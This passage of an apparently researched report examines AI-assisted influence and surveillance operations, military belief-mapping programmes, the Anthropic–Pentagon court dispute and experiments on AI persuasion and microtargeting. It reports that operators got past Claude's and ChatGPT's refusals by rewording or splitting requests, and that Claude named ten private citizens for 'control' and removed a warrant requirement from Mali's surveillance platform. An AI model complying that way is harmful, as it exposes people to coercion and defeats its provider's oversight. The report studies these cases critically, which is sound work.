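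Refusals worked best on the most blatant requests. In the Syrian case, Claude declined to help with covert interrogation or to create fake characters on a large scale. In the Central African Republic, it refused a request to name real people as militants, which was meant to provoke security forces into acting against them. The operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. Those claims were still propaganda, but they were less likely to get a particular person arrested or killed, so the refusal probably did some good.

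Other users got much of what they wanted by rewording their requests or splitting them into parts. The Malaysian operator negotiated milder language after refusals and kept building. Claude refused to write a Chinese report on "stability maintenance", the suppression of unrest and dissent, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named 10 private citizens for "control". The measures included coercive questioning and close monitoring of their movements. In a related case, it complied over many sessions without intervention. The Iranian units were refused when they openly asked for profiling or propaganda, but they often got help with the software behind it. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards did not work consistently.

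It is hard to say how well refusals work overall. Anthropic gives only one refusal rate, from an Iranian malware case. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests in that case, but was less consistent when the user split the work into small tasks. Neither company has published a comparable figure for profiling.

Even a firm refusal may not stop an operation. In October 2025 the Chinese police user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a progress report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI found matching posts online, but few people had seen them. The most popular meme it found on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views, and no video on one YouTube channel had more than four views. Nothing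 suggests that the refusal caused the campaign's failure, since the same unit's posts usually attracted little interest.

### Bans and shared evidence

Anthropic stopped the S2T project during its pilot, but the MEK-linked operators had already held their conversations and compiled their files by the time it banned them. Closing their Claude accounts does not delete those files, and operators can also keep downloaded software and their fake accounts on other platforms. After OpenAI banned one Chinese network from ChatGPT, part of it continued to post on X.

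Operators can also come back. One person in rural Bangladesh, who produced fake news for supporters of the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024, rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Anthropic expected further attempts, so it built methods to detect that operator's habits.

The companies therefore share indicators, such as account names, web addresses and patterns of behaviour. When people OpenAI had already banned returned to ChatGPT, OpenAI warned Anthropic about suspected fake accounts, and the tip led Anthropic to the Kenyan operation. OpenAI began investigating the Russian commentary on Africa after a lead from Meta, and a group that investigates the Wagner mercenary organisation alerted Anthropic to the radio operation. These are successes the companies chose to publish, so the number of missed operations remains unknown.

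Sharing evidence with governments has gone less smoothly in Malaysia. On 18 November 2026 the regulator was seeking more information from Anthropic, according to The Star's *MCMC seeks details from Anthropic over alleged AI use in political manipulation* (2026). Five days later the investigation had made no progress, according to Morden's *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response* (2026). Teo Nie Ching, the deputy communications minister, told parliament that the regulator was still waiting for an answer and had no new information. An opposition member complained that she had given the same reply on 11 November. Sharing this evidence with the regulator is awkward because the operator had tried to sell to it, but Anthropic has not publicly given that as a reason for the delay. Without the underlying records, Malaysian investigators cannot easily test either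 Anthropic's attribution or the Turkish company's denial.

### Moving to local models

The weakest point in AI providers' controls is that a customer can stop using the provider's service. A consultant working for Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build Lakana 360, a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part of the platform that writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number. Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended the design work but could not affect the finished platform, because it runs on the intelligence service's own computers with a local model.

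Lakana 360 collects calls and messages rather than mapping beliefs, but a belief map could run the same way. Qwen3's results on the Chinese interviews suggest that labelling does not need the strongest model. No one in Anthropic's surveillance cases used the company's most powerful models.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that some operators have moved to open-source models when the company's safeguards and bans caused too much friction. The Chinese police teams that OpenAI described may already rely on such models. In one report, the police claimed that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, although OpenAI could not confirm this.

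Yet many operators still choose commercial services. In June 2026 OpenAI found people in China using ChatGPT to criticise American AI, and OpenAI could not explain why they hadn't used a Chinese model. Perhaps ChatGPT was more convenient or wrote better English. While commercial services have such advantages, a refusal or ban deprives an operator of a useful tool, and the company may notice the next attempt. Once an operator moves the work to a local model, the company can no longer see or refuse the requests.

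## Military programmes that model foreign populations with AI

Armed forces also develop their own ways of mapping foreign populations and publish some of the research. The best-documented American programme is Habitus, which predicted opinions on mining in Ghana's Ashanti region about as well as GPT-4 did with a search engine. Much less evidence exists about the more ambitious systems that American planners have since requested or proposed, or about a model that the Israeli army reportedly built from intercepted Palestinian conversations.

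### Predicting opinion in Ashanti

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched Habitus in January 2020 to give commanders an "insider" view of unfamiliar places. In DARPA's *Enhancing Stability Operations in Under-governed Regions* (2020), programme manager Bart Russell cites the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016. Response teams focused on medical problems and overlooked burials, where relatives risked infection by touching and washing the dead. Russell thought it impractical to pay an expert to talk to every community, so DARPA wanted methods that would work in many places.

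*Retrieval Augmented Generation of Subjective Explanations for Socioeconomic Scenarios* (Dumitru, Alexeeva and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that draws on about 70,000 English-language articles (1.3 million sentences) from seven Ghanaian news sites. The researchers used two programs to pick out useful sentences. The first was a classifier that looked for sentences reporting what local people believe or feel, and the researchers kept only those it scored above 97% confidence. One sentence reported that 74% of Ghanaians think nobody should be permitted to mine illegally on a small scale, a practice known locally as *galamsey*. That figure comes from a poll, so the system was partly reusing existing poll data.

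The second program used fixed rules to find sentences claiming that one thing causes another. When the researchers checked 50 of these sentences, 76% contained the right kind of claim. Some of the others were too vague, and some were recommendations, such as a call for Ghana to encourage larger farms.

Each test question described an imaginary event and asked for the most likely reason. In one, the government cut the wait for a mining licence from three years to three months, and applications tripled. Two of the five possible answers were that illegal miners had gone to work for a Chinese company and that they had turned to small-scale farming. The system picked the news sentences closest in meaning to the question. GPT-4 then used them to argue for each answer separately before ranking all five. Because GPT-4 tended to favour whichever answer came first, the researchers repeated each question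 with the answers reordered so that each one came first once.

To turn the rankings into a forecast, they gave an answer more points the higher it ranked and added up its points across the runs. Then they applied this formula:

predicted share = e^(γ × the answer's points) ÷ the sum of e^(γ × points) over all the answers

The setting γ controls how strongly the forecast favours the leading answer. With γ at 0.2, three answers with 3, 5 and 1 points would get about 32%, 47% and 21%. (The paper uses the same points as an example, but its printed percentages add up to 110%.)

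GPT-4 also wrote an essay to explain each forecast. One question was why illegal mining had fallen after a Chinese mine opened. GPT-4's essay cited the prospect of a formal job as a strong reason for Ghanaians to stop, and quoted the 74% figure. When GPT-4 was given a different set of sentences, its essay said that Chinese miners may have taken legal jobs to improve their image, because Ghanaians resented Chinese involvement in illegal mining.

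### Checking the forecasts against a survey

RAND, which had run the Viet Cong interviews six decades earlier, wrote the test. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, commissioned a survey to find out how people in Ashanti would actually answer. In August and September 2023, local interviewers questioned members of 1,782 households that farmed, mined or kept animals. They spoke English or Twi, a local language, and began by reading out a statement telling people they could refuse. These conditions were much better for getting honest answers than a visit from a Human Terrain Team. The statement also said the answers would help DARPA learn about residents' perspectives, but the paper does not say whether interviewers explained what DARPA is.

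The score was the gap between the predicted and actual shares, averaged across the answers. If residents split 40, 30, 20, 5 and 5% and the system predicted 30, 30, 20, 10 and 10%, the gaps would be 10, 0, 0, 5 and 5, for an average of 4 percentage points.

RAND also built simpler systems for comparison. The strongest had GPT-4 play about 25 invented Ghanaians per question, each with an age, sex and city, and let it search Google before answering. Each simulated person cost about 50 cents, or around $12 per question. The team's best system did about as well as RAND's strongest over the seven questions, and Dumitru and colleagues acknowledge that it was only marginally better than RAND's systems overall. Without the news articles, the team's system lost some accuracy but still came close to RAND's strongest. Both sides had also tuned their settings, which could easily change the ranking with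 only seven questions.

This comparison didn't test the most original part of the system, the two filters that select sentences expressing a belief or a cause. The version that the researchers compared with the survey used sentences selected by topic alone. They tested the filters only on the essays, which a subject expert and a linguist scored from 0 to 10 without knowing what text GPT-4 had been given. Essays scored higher when GPT-4 had news sentences to quote, and higher still when these reported beliefs. However, the two raters had few instructions and liked relevant quotations, so they may have rewarded essays for looking well supported. The survey recorded which answers residents chose but not how they would have argued for them, so it cannot show whether the essays resemble their thinking.

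Dumitru and colleagues worry that English-language news gives a biased picture of the population. They write that they intend the tools to help the people of the area make their own decisions, not for use by third parties. That intention is hard to reconcile with the aims of Habitus, the DARPA programme that paid for the work. DARPA wanted to inform military commanders, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers seek to encapsulate human experience into computational models for military decision-making* reports that its call for proposals also stressed understanding how to "influence local systems". RAND tested a small offline model because future users might need to handle classified information. DARPA now lists Habitus as complete but does not name any unit that uses the results.

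### What Special Operations Command asked for

US Special Operations Command wants software that can study foreign audiences and argue with them. *Pentagon Document* (Biddle, 2025) describes a list of technology that the command hoped to buy within five to seven years. The list includes cameras, sensors, directed-energy weapons and teams of AI agents "to increase the scale of influence operations". The command says the internet moves too fast for its staff to engage an audience adequately, and it hopes software will let it "control narratives and influence audiences in real time" and "suppress dissenting arguments".

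The command also asks for a way to access the profiles and networks of people who try to counter or discredit its messages, and to use that information to write messages aimed at them. This would combine person targeting with message targeting, because the software would have to identify opponents before tailoring messages to them. Some opponents would be hostile propagandists, but others could be journalists or ordinary people who had noticed that a claim was false. Anyone who wanted to silence these people could also use the resulting list.

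The document does not show that a contractor has built such a system or that soldiers have used one. Dan Lessard, a spokesman for the command, told The Intercept that its AI tools require human oversight and decision-making, and that its online influence operations do not target Americans. Human oversight may be hard to reconcile with the speed the command wants, because having an officer approve every reply would again slow the replies down. If he approves only a general plan, a false or dangerous message may go out without anyone reading it.

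### Rehearsing a campaign on simulated people

*Culturally Aligned Validated Population Simulation for Credible Deterrence in the Information Environment* (Volkova, 2026) proposes that planners test messages on simulated populations before releasing them. The operator creates simulated individuals and communities with cultural backgrounds, psychological profiles and cognitive biases. One set of AI agents drafts messages, attacks them as an opponent might and revises them. The simulated people then react, and the planner sees how their opinions and emotions change and how far the messages spread. Volkova's team is adapting the simulated people to the Philippines, China and Taiwan for American forces in the Indo-Pacific.

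Volkova argues that ordinary training on a community's posts teaches a model how its members talk but not what they value. Her team therefore identifies the kinds of content that are common in a community, treats them as what its members accept, and trains the model to prefer such replies to rarer ones. In tests on posts about the war in Ukraine from Telegram, X and the Russian network VK, the method made the model's replies more similar to real posts.

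Similar replies do not prove that the simulated people would change their minds when real people do. Training a model to prefer common views could also make simulated people even more alike, a problem described in the section on social media. A propagandist could also use fake accounts to post a view thousands of times and make it look widely accepted. Volkova says that content improved in this way reduces false beliefs and increases constructive sharing, but the abstract gives no figures.

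### Guardrails for offensive operations

In his essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Yayboke argues that American writers on AI and propaganda have concentrated on defence, and that the United States should also use AI agents offensively. His proposed safeguards would bar using the agents on Americans or letting them produce content that encourages or excuses harm to civilians. People would control the operation at several points, and agents would simulate thousands of possible outcomes to spot risks in advance.

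The ban on domestic use and the rule on civilian harm are clear enough to enforce if someone outside the operation can inspect it. The simulations are a weaker safeguard, because repeating a simulation thousands of times does not correct a mistaken assumption about how people will react. Yayboke also writes that the United States need not "play fair" against foreign targets who will not restrain themselves. His guardrails don't rule out deceiving foreign civilians, and they don't limit what operators may record about each person or how long they may keep it.

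### A model built from intercepted conversations

The clearest reported case of an army developing a language model to target individuals comes from Israel. In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the army's electronic surveillance unit, was training a model on a vast collection of intercepted Palestinian communications. Intelligence officers would be able to question it, as they would a chatbot, about the people they were monitoring. The unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether it was in use yet.

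The army would not discuss the model and told the Guardian only that it used various intelligence methods to identify and thwart terrorist activity. One of the reporters' sources said that in the West Bank, AI also helped him track human rights activists and Palestinian construction.

Private calls, like the messages in the MEK-linked operation, are probably more candid than public posts. They also reveal far more that an army could use to threaten someone. An officer could still get a wrong answer, because a model trained on many people's conversations can combine details from several of them into a plausible statement about one person. The officer may never notice the error without checking the original recording.

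### Less violence or cheaper coercion

Military supporters of this research, like the founders of the Human Terrain System, argue that armies do less harm when they understand the people around them. The white paper *What Do Others Think* (Grynkewich, Cabayan and colleagues, 2018) makes this case for what its preface calls "empathetic understanding". One contributor, Colonel Scott Thomson, blames repeated strategic failures on a lack of human understanding. Russell's Ebola example supports the general point, since knowing about the burials earlier could have slowed the epidemic.

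The white paper treats empathy as a way to get people to behave as the United States wants. An officer who understands what a village fears could remove the cause or threaten to make it worse. Another contributor, Jason Spitaletta, discusses methods that intelligence agencies developed to assess foreign leaders from a distance, and adds that the growth of personal data online may make those methods usable on ordinary people.

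The main objection is that AI makes this kind of coercion possible with far fewer people. If a security service intercepts 80,000 hours of calls a day, it would need 10,000 people working eight-hour shifts to listen to them all. If a model transcribes the calls and passes on 1% of them, 100 people can do the listening. The service would no longer have to limit its monitoring to a few families, though it may still miss most of what matters and suspect many innocent people.

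Both arguments can be right, because they mostly concern different kinds of information. A health team can learn about burial customs without knowing who attended which funeral, and the Habitus forecasts concerned the whole of Ashanti rather than named miners. Such knowledge can do much to help an army avoid needless harm. A searchable record of each person's conversations adds relatively little help but greatly increases the army's power over individuals. Leaving out names is still only a partial safeguard, as the bombing of Vietnamese hamlets showed.

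### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court over a dispute that began when the company tried to restrict the military's use of its model, Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) states that American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that came to allow foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Neither restriction would prevent an analyst from using Claude to map the beliefs of a foreign population.

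Anthropic argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to act lawfully was not enough. It also thought that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended and was not reliable enough for autonomous killing.

The Pentagon answered that elected and appointed officials, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses lawful technology. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defence secretary), called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said no vendor would have a veto. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a military that depends on a model cannot plan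 properly if the supplier reserves control over lawful uses. He works for the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief supporting the government.

The practical value of Anthropic's limits was uncertain because they existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see what the military did with Claude. The company had found the Malaysian and Iranian operations in its own records, but it could not have detected a breach by the Pentagon that way.

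Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept his terms. The company refused on 26 February, and the next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that allows the government to exclude a company from defence contracts. As Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, he did this under two separate laws, which is why two courts have ruled on the dispute:

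| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law that Hegseth used | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the label for the time being | 8 April: refused to suspend the label |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

The California court found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic could secretly access Claude after delivery, but it backed away from this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. The court doubted that officials feared sabotage, because they had kept negotiating with Anthropic after applying the label and were still discussing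 work on its newer model, Mythos.

The appeals court gave the Pentagon more discretion to make that judgement. Judge Gregory Katsas said at the May hearing that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. His majority opinion held that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

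On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) predicted that it would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon won't have to accept the company's limits on surveillance, because both sides agree that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that many others had never raised such concerns.

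## Whether knowing people's beliefs makes persuasion more effective

Propagandists, companies and armies map people's beliefs partly because they expect this to make persuasion more effective. Experiments only modestly support this expectation. AI chatbots can change people's opinions a good deal while knowing almost nothing about them, and in the largest study, using personal information increased the persuasive effect by less than half a percentage point. Belief maps may be more useful for deciding whom to contact than for tailoring messages, but researchers have tested that use much less.

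### The gain from message targeting

A campaign with several messages can send everyone the one that works best on average, or it can send each person the one that works best on them. The gain from message targeting is the difference:

gain = average effect when each person gets their best message − average effect of the best single message

Suppose a population has two equal-sized groups, and a campaign has two messages. The table shows how many points each message moves each group's opinion.

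| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Message B | 1 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Best message for each group | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |

The best single message, A, moves people by 2.5 points on average. Perfect targeting moves them by 3.5 points, one point more, so most of the effect comes from having a decent message.

Now suppose the campaign's map puts only 70% of people in the right group:

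Group 1: 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1

Group 2: 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4

The average is 2.75, so three quarters of the gain is lost. If the map is right 60% of the time, the gain is zero. Below that, the campaign would do better to ignore the map and send A to everyone. Errors reduce the gain this much because anyone placed in the wrong group gets the message that works worst on them.

The campaign also has to know how each group responds to each message, which a belief map does not record. The map may show that hill villagers put security first, but only a trial can show whether a story about bandits moves them more than one about corruption. Jacobs-Harukawa ran such a trial during the 2020 American election. He showed people one of five anti-Biden advertisements at random and used their responses to train a model that predicted the effect of each. *Does Microtargeting Work?* (2021) also describes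 a more basic obstacle, that political scientists consistently find advertisements to have small and uniform effects. If message A moved two groups by 4 and 3 points and message B moved them by 2 and 1, the campaign should show everyone A and would gain nothing from targeting.

### How persuasive the AI is to begin with

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven leading models with standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. The models were more persuasive than the advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

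In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with people who had proven skill at persuasion. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The best human persuaders could win £1,000. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a non-political chat, and how much further the AI moved it.

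| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI probably won by producing more material. Its replies averaged 294 words and started in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human reply length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. True and false claims seemed to help about equally.

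In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. The persuaders chose their own approach, so this is weak evidence about which approach is best, but it doesn't suggest that learning people's values helps to persuade them.

The AI was also better at getting people to act. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7p, and the AI increased it by about 21p.

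When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign would therefore have to reach people shortly before a vote, or keep talking to them.

### What personal information adds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of personalisation. In the study, 19 models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, and the researchers tried three ways of using personal information. The first gave the model the person's rating of the policy and their written reasons for it. The second trained the model on successful conversations that included this information and nine personal facts, such as age and party. The third used a separate model,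 trained on the same kinds of information, to pick the most promising of several draft replies.

Personalisation added 0.43 points on average (margin of error 0.22 to 0.64), and no form of it added more than one point. Other changes had much larger effects. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added about 2.3 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive, and one version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an earlier version. Telling a model to fit its argument to the listener's moral values (moral reframing) worked less well than just telling it to be persuasive.

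This test favored belief maps, since a person's own explanation of their view is about as good as any information a map could contain. But the chatbots without this information could learn some of it during the conversation, because conversations averaged seven turns and people tend to say why they disagree. The 0.43 points therefore measure the value of knowing someone's beliefs before a conversation starts. Advance knowledge might matter more for leaflets, which offer no chance to learn a reader's beliefs along the way.

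In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), GPT-4 wrote each participant a 200-word message using up to nine of their political and demographic attributes, a set of false attributes, or none. The generic messages moved opinion by 6.2 points, the correctly targeted ones by 4.8 and the wrongly targeted ones by 3.1. The gap between the generic and correctly targeted messages could be due to chance, but on sanctions against China the targeted messages did clearly worse, at 7.3 points against 11.9. On support for NATO, correctly targeted messages moved opinion by 5.6 points and wrongly targeted ones by only one. Messages using nine attributes were no more persuasive than those using one.

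Argyle, Busby and colleagues got a similar result in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025). Most of their AI messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, but customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a single generic one.

The best-known evidence for personalisation comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person for ten minutes. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The odds that participants would move towards their opponent's side were 81% higher when they debated GPT-4 with this information than when they debated a person without it. The odds were 22% higher for GPT-4 without the information, a difference that could be due to chance.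 Human opponents did no better with the information than without it.

The paper originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal information than without it. In September 2026 the researchers corrected a calculation error, and the result was no longer significant. According to their *Author Correction* (2026), personal information raised GPT-4's odds of persuading people by an estimated 49%, with a margin of error from a 3% reduction to a 128% increase.

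Choosing among finished advertisements has given better results. In experiments from 2023, Ben Tappin and colleagues found that choosing each person's advertisement by one attribute, such as party, could be 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the single best advertisement. The benefit varied between issues, and adding more attributes did not increase it. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News, "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works," apparently referring to targeting on many attributes at once. A campaign can get the benefit of targeting by party from a list of registered party members, without knowing anything else about their beliefs.

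Knowing people's personalities may also make persuasion more effective. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that people rated political advertisements as slightly more persuasive when the style matched their personality. It estimated that matching would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000. People counted as persuaded if they rated the advertisement above the middle of a five-point scale, which is a much weaker effect than changing a vote. Warnings may not protect people much. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that personality-matched advertisements kept their advantage even when a pop-up warned people about them.

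### Why the results differ

Researchers disagree partly because they compare different things. The 81% figure from the debates compares GPT-4 with personal information to human opponents, so it combines the model's general ability with the value of the information. Isolating the gain defined above requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the information, and 150 debates of each kind were too few to measure that gain well.

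The personality studies also measured whether people found an advertisement persuasive or thought it suited people like them. People can think either without changing their opinion of the policy.

The way a campaign tailors its messages also matters. A campaign that chooses among tested advertisements knows something about how people react to them. GPT-4 had to predict what would appeal to, for example, a religious Democrat in her fifties. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that it may have been wrong about what such people believe or stereotyped them, so that its tailored messages put them off. Simulated populations have the same weakness. Using people's own words should reduce this problem, but the 2025 experiments did so and still found only a small gain.

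Targeting may help more when messages are short. In the debates, GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it could not persuade people by giving them many facts, and the choice of argument may have mattered more. However, Salvi and colleagues found little difference in measured style between the texts it wrote with and without personal information.

Personal information probably makes a chatbot slightly more persuasive, by less than one point. The gain may be larger for short advertisements on issues where groups respond differently, but knowing a simple fact such as party membership may provide most of that gain.

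### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Most of these experiments paid people to read a political message or discuss politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that had to wait for the subject to come up. They built an assistant like ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally. The other two groups used a normal assistant, and at the end one of these groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

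The covert campaign moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, though the 1-point shift could be due to chance.

The assistant had few chances to persuade people about basic income because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had had a conversation that mentioned it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject. Overall, it came up in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

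Rare exposure explains only part of the weak result. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the assistant's argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those who heard it because of the experiment was about 0.07 standard deviations (0.034 ÷ 0.51). That is still a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were shorter, with a median of 54 words in the sentences about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Their effect may also have faded before the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before that survey, the estimated effect of hearing the argument was 0.14 standard deviations, although these people may differ from the rest in other ways.

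The assistant already knew which side each person was on, which is the most relevant information a belief map could have given it. But knowing this could not make anyone want to talk about basic income. Velez and colleagues also used earlier conversations to predict who would give the assistant the most chances to persuade them. The top third had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their views did not change more.

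People in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Suspicion can also weaken persuasion. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison found that ChatGPT was less effective at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased.

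A more determined company might do better by training a model to persuade or by raising the subject more often, although users would then be more likely to notice. Most influence operations do not control their targets' chatbot. They have to start conversations through fake accounts or through someone their targets already trust. The MEK-linked operators took the second approach when they impersonated an activist to his own contacts. None of these experiments covers persuasion through a trusted contact, and the persuaders in the 2026 contest were all strangers to the people they talked to.

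### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica became famous for claiming that it could use personality profiles to influence voters. It was the brand that a British company, SCL, used for much of its political work. Its marketing material included the claim "Over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans". Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), investigated the company by examining 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents. In its final letter to Parliament (2020), the ICO said the 5,000 figure may have been exaggerated.

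The personality data came from Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at the University of Cambridge. About 300,000 Facebook users took a quiz in his app, which also collected data on their friends, up to 87 million people in all. Kogan used the quiz answers and the pages people had "liked" to predict personality traits, including those of friends who had not taken the quiz. SCL matched the results to about 30 million American voters by name, date of birth and location. It then used software to predict each voter's party loyalty and other attitudes, and to group similar voters for advertising.

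A list of the company's datasets from September 2015 shows how little of this concerned personality:

| Data | Approximate entries per person | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| Personality inventories | 10 | 30 million |
| Facebook likes | 570 | 30 million |
| Voter files | 50 | 160 million |
| Consumer data, Acxiom and Infogroup | 500 | 160 million |
| Consumer data, DataTrust | 3,000 | 100 million |

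Most of the methods were standard too. The company tried well-known algorithms from free software libraries and kept whichever predicted best. The ICO found that the models had some success with people whose data was used to train them, but thought they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Staff also doubted the predictions and worried about their bosses' public claims. The gain from targeting shrinks quickly as a map of beliefs becomes less accurate, so these doubts matter more than the number of data points.

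Nobody can calculate how many votes the profiles changed. The ICO suspected that campaigns had used some of the data, possibly including in the 2016 presidential election, but could not establish which data they used in which advertisements. It found that Kogan's data could not have influenced the Brexit referendum because the data he shared covered American voters. SCL had done only limited work for the Leave.EU campaign, on UK Independence Party membership data.

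Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) objected to some Brexit supporters presenting the letter as proof that there had been no wrongdoing, when it was a limited reply to a parliamentary committee's questions. The objection is fair, since taking millions of people's data is wrong whether or not it wins an election. Facebook paid a £500,000 fine, and SCL's director, Alexander Nix, was banned from running companies for seven years. But the case is poor evidence that psychological profiles can swing elections. The later personality experiments make a small effect plausible, though they measured how people rated advertisements, not how they voted.

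### Choosing whom to reach

Survey experiments usually assign the issue, pay people for their attention and report the average change in opinion. A real campaign chooses its issues and its audience, and a belief map could help with both. *On or off topic?* (Chu, Otto and colleagues, 2023) followed voters during a campaign and found that they considered advertisements about subjects they cared about more persuasive. Voters who liked an advertisement were then more likely to vote for the party behind it, although they may already have favoured that party.

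A campaign can also win votes without changing anyone's mind, by raising turnout among its supporters. Suppose 10,000 voters are evenly divided between two parties, and a reminder raises turnout by two percentage points. If one party sends the reminder to everyone, each party gains 100 votes and the margin doesn't change. If it sends the reminder only to its own supporters, it gains 100 votes and the other party gains none. If it relies on a map that is right 70% of the time, its list of 5,000 supposed supporters would include 1,500 people who support the other party, so it would gain 70 votes and the other party 30. That is a net gain of 40 votes, none of which comes from message targeting, because everyone on the list gets the same message.

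The same calculation applies to discouraging an opponent's supporters from voting. Eldar and Hidir's *Political influence through microtargeting* uses a mathematical model of an election to argue that a campaign's best strategy can be to target groups that favour its opponent. Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, examined whether targeted advertisements reduced turnout in the 2016 American election. They recorded the Facebook advertisements that participants saw in the last six weeks before the election and checked official records to see who had voted. The advertisements they counted as voter suppression included calls to boycott the election and false information about how to vote. Non-white voters in majority non-white counties of closely contested states saw more of these advertisements than other people did.

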